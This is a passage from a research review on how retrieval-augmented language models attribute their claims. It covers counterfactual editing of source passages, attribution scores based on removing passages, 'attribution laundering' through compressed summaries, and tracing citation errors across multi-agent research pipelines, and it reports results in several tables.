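Changing the fact in the sources tests more directly where a claim came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with six open models in *Cited but Unused*. If the passages said the Tarnwick library opened in 1931, for example, the researchers would change every "1931" to "1956" and ask again. A model that answers 1956 has used the passages, and one that still answers 1931 has used its memory. The researchers discarded answers that gave neither year.

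| Model | Claims from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% |

The models cited passages for these claims about as often as for the others. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cited a passage for each of the 35 claims it made from memory, although every passage now gave a different number.

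At first the researchers edited the fact in the text of the passages but not in their titles, so a model could read the original year in a title and the test would count its answer as memory. Editing the titles too lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

The rate also depends on how implausible the new date is. For the same model, it was 4.6 percent when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3 percent when it moved by 120 to 200. A model that rejects a passage dating the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 may have processed the passage and correctly treated the date as false. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the false value and the true one, with a note that the source seemed wrong.

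This test measures whether the model follows its memory or the passages when the two conflict. In ordinary use they mostly agree, and then an answer may depend on both and have no single origin. A model can also know an answer and still follow the passages. The 7-billion-parameter model could have answered 220 of the questions without any passages, but it followed the edited passages on 191 of them.

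Abbas and colleagues also tried to use entailment models to detect which claims came from memory, but these did no better than guessing. They explain that a language model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its claim, so a support check can't detect a problem. That argument is sound for ordinary use, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it. The edited passages contained a different number, so a good support check should have failed nearly every claim from memory. The entailment models apparently missed the changed numbers, a familiar problem with pairs like "1931" and "1913".

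### Removing passages

Another group of methods removes text from the model's input and measures how much less probable the claim becomes. SelfCite's training reward works this way. *Attributing Response to Context* (2026) compares the model's probabilities with and without each sentence of the input and needs no extra training.

Abbas and colleagues tested how well such methods pick out the claims from memory that their edits had revealed. The table gives their AUROC, for which guessing would score 0.50:

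| What the method measures | Average over six models |
|---|---|
| whether the passages entail the claim | 0.51 |
| the drop in probability when one passage is missing | 0.61 |
| the probability with only the cited text (sufficiency) | 0.67 |
| the effect of removing all passages, over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| the effect of removing all passages, at the disputed number only | 0.79 |

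ContextCite, a method that removes many random combinations of text, scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on.

Removing a passage is a poor test of where the model got a claim, because another passage or the model's memory often keeps the claim probable. The same problem can mislead SelfCite's reward. Editing the passage instead introduces a conflicting answer, so the model has to produce one answer or the other.

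Looking only at the disputed number helps because the other words in the sentence are mostly easy to predict. But even the best of these signals mainly detects whether the model could already produce the number without the passages. Among claims the 7-billion-parameter model could have made without them, the score fell to 0.65. If a system used the signal to warn readers, more than half of its warnings would be false for every model tested. The tester also needs to know which number is in doubt and to have the model's token probabilities, which the closed frontier models don't provide.

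### Sources summarised on the way

The link between a citation and its source can also be lost before the answering model starts to write. Some systems shorten the retrieved passages to save computation, and the model reads and cites the shortened text. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives such citations an "emitted" score, which compares the answer with the text the model read, and a "grounded" score, which compares it with the original passages.

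These are the results for citation precision on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions:

| What the model reads | Share of the original text | Emitted | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| full passages | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| selected whole sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| passages with many words deleted | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| a summary written by a model | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Summaries look far better than full passages on the emitted score. They are short and easy to repeat accurately, but nobody has checked whether they are right. Mody calls it "attribution laundering" when a system treats agreement with such a summary as evidence that the source supports the claim. In one example, an answer says that Virginia has 34 state parks and cites "Document 1", which is the summary. It gives the same number but has no link to the page it came from.

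The grounded scores for summaries are probably too low, however. The summaries don't record their sources, so the software has to infer them. It takes the ten original sentences that share the most words with a piece of summary and keeps any that entail the whole piece on their own. If none do, the citation scores zero, even if it is correct. This can happen when a summary combines the number of state parks from one sentence with the number of state forests from another, because neither sentence entails the whole piece. The software found a source for only about 41 percent of the summary text.

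The result for the method that deletes words is a good reason to doubt the scores. Its grounded score is only 0.10, even though everything in its output comes from the original passages. Deleting words can change the meaning of a text, but hardly that often. A second entailment model gave a similar gap for the summaries on 100 of the questions (0.78 and 0.13). This makes a quirk of the first model less likely, but doesn't address sources that the search missed. No person has checked the scores.

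Selecting whole sentences keeps the link to the source, and the two scores then agree. But the share of expected answers that the model gave fell from 0.34 with full passages to 0.26 with selected sentences.

Research agents can lose track of their sources at several points, because one agent searches, another takes notes and a third writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game of telephone. They checked sentences from each agent against that agent's input and looked for four kinds of error: a claim that the input doesn't support, a claim taken from uncited input, a missing citation and an incomplete set of citations.

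In one system, MS-Agent, summaries of single pages had errors in only 0.9 percent of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, where the search agent summarises all the results of a query together, 62 percent of summary sentences had errors. Even so, 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the agent that wrote the report, and most of these were citation mistakes rather than unsupported claims. An LLM made these judgments and matched human labels on 38 of 50 sentences, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

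Hirsch and colleagues told the writing agent not to use uncited information and replaced the intermediate notes with the original snippets. These two simple changes raised citation recall by 5 points and precision by 3 to 7 points without reducing the quality of the reports.

### What sentence and source pairs can reveal

A reader can find some of these failures by checking the finished text against its sources, but finding others requires the system's records or a new run of the model.

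| Question | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| Does the cited page support the sentence? | the sentence and the page |
| Does the original page support a sentence that cites a summary? | the sentence and the original page |
| Which agent introduced the error? | the text that passed between the agents |
| Does the citation follow copied words? | a way to edit the passages and run the model again |
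| Does the answer follow the passages when they contradict memory? | a way to edit the passages and run the model again |
| How much does each passage raise the probability of the claim? | the model's token probabilities |
| What inside the model triggers the citation? | the model's internal values |

With a source-linked corpus alone, a tester can answer only the first two questions, but the corpus can also provide material for the tests that edit passages. With a record from MegaWika 2, a tester could change the library's opening year in the scraped page, ask a model to write the sentence from that page, and see which year it gives. This test is demanding because models have probably seen the original sentence in training and could easily give the original year from memory.

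The corpus also doesn't show where human writers got their claims. A Wikipedia editor may write a sentence from memory, then search for a page that supports it and cite that page. The resulting pair of sentence and source looks just like one from an editor who read the page first.
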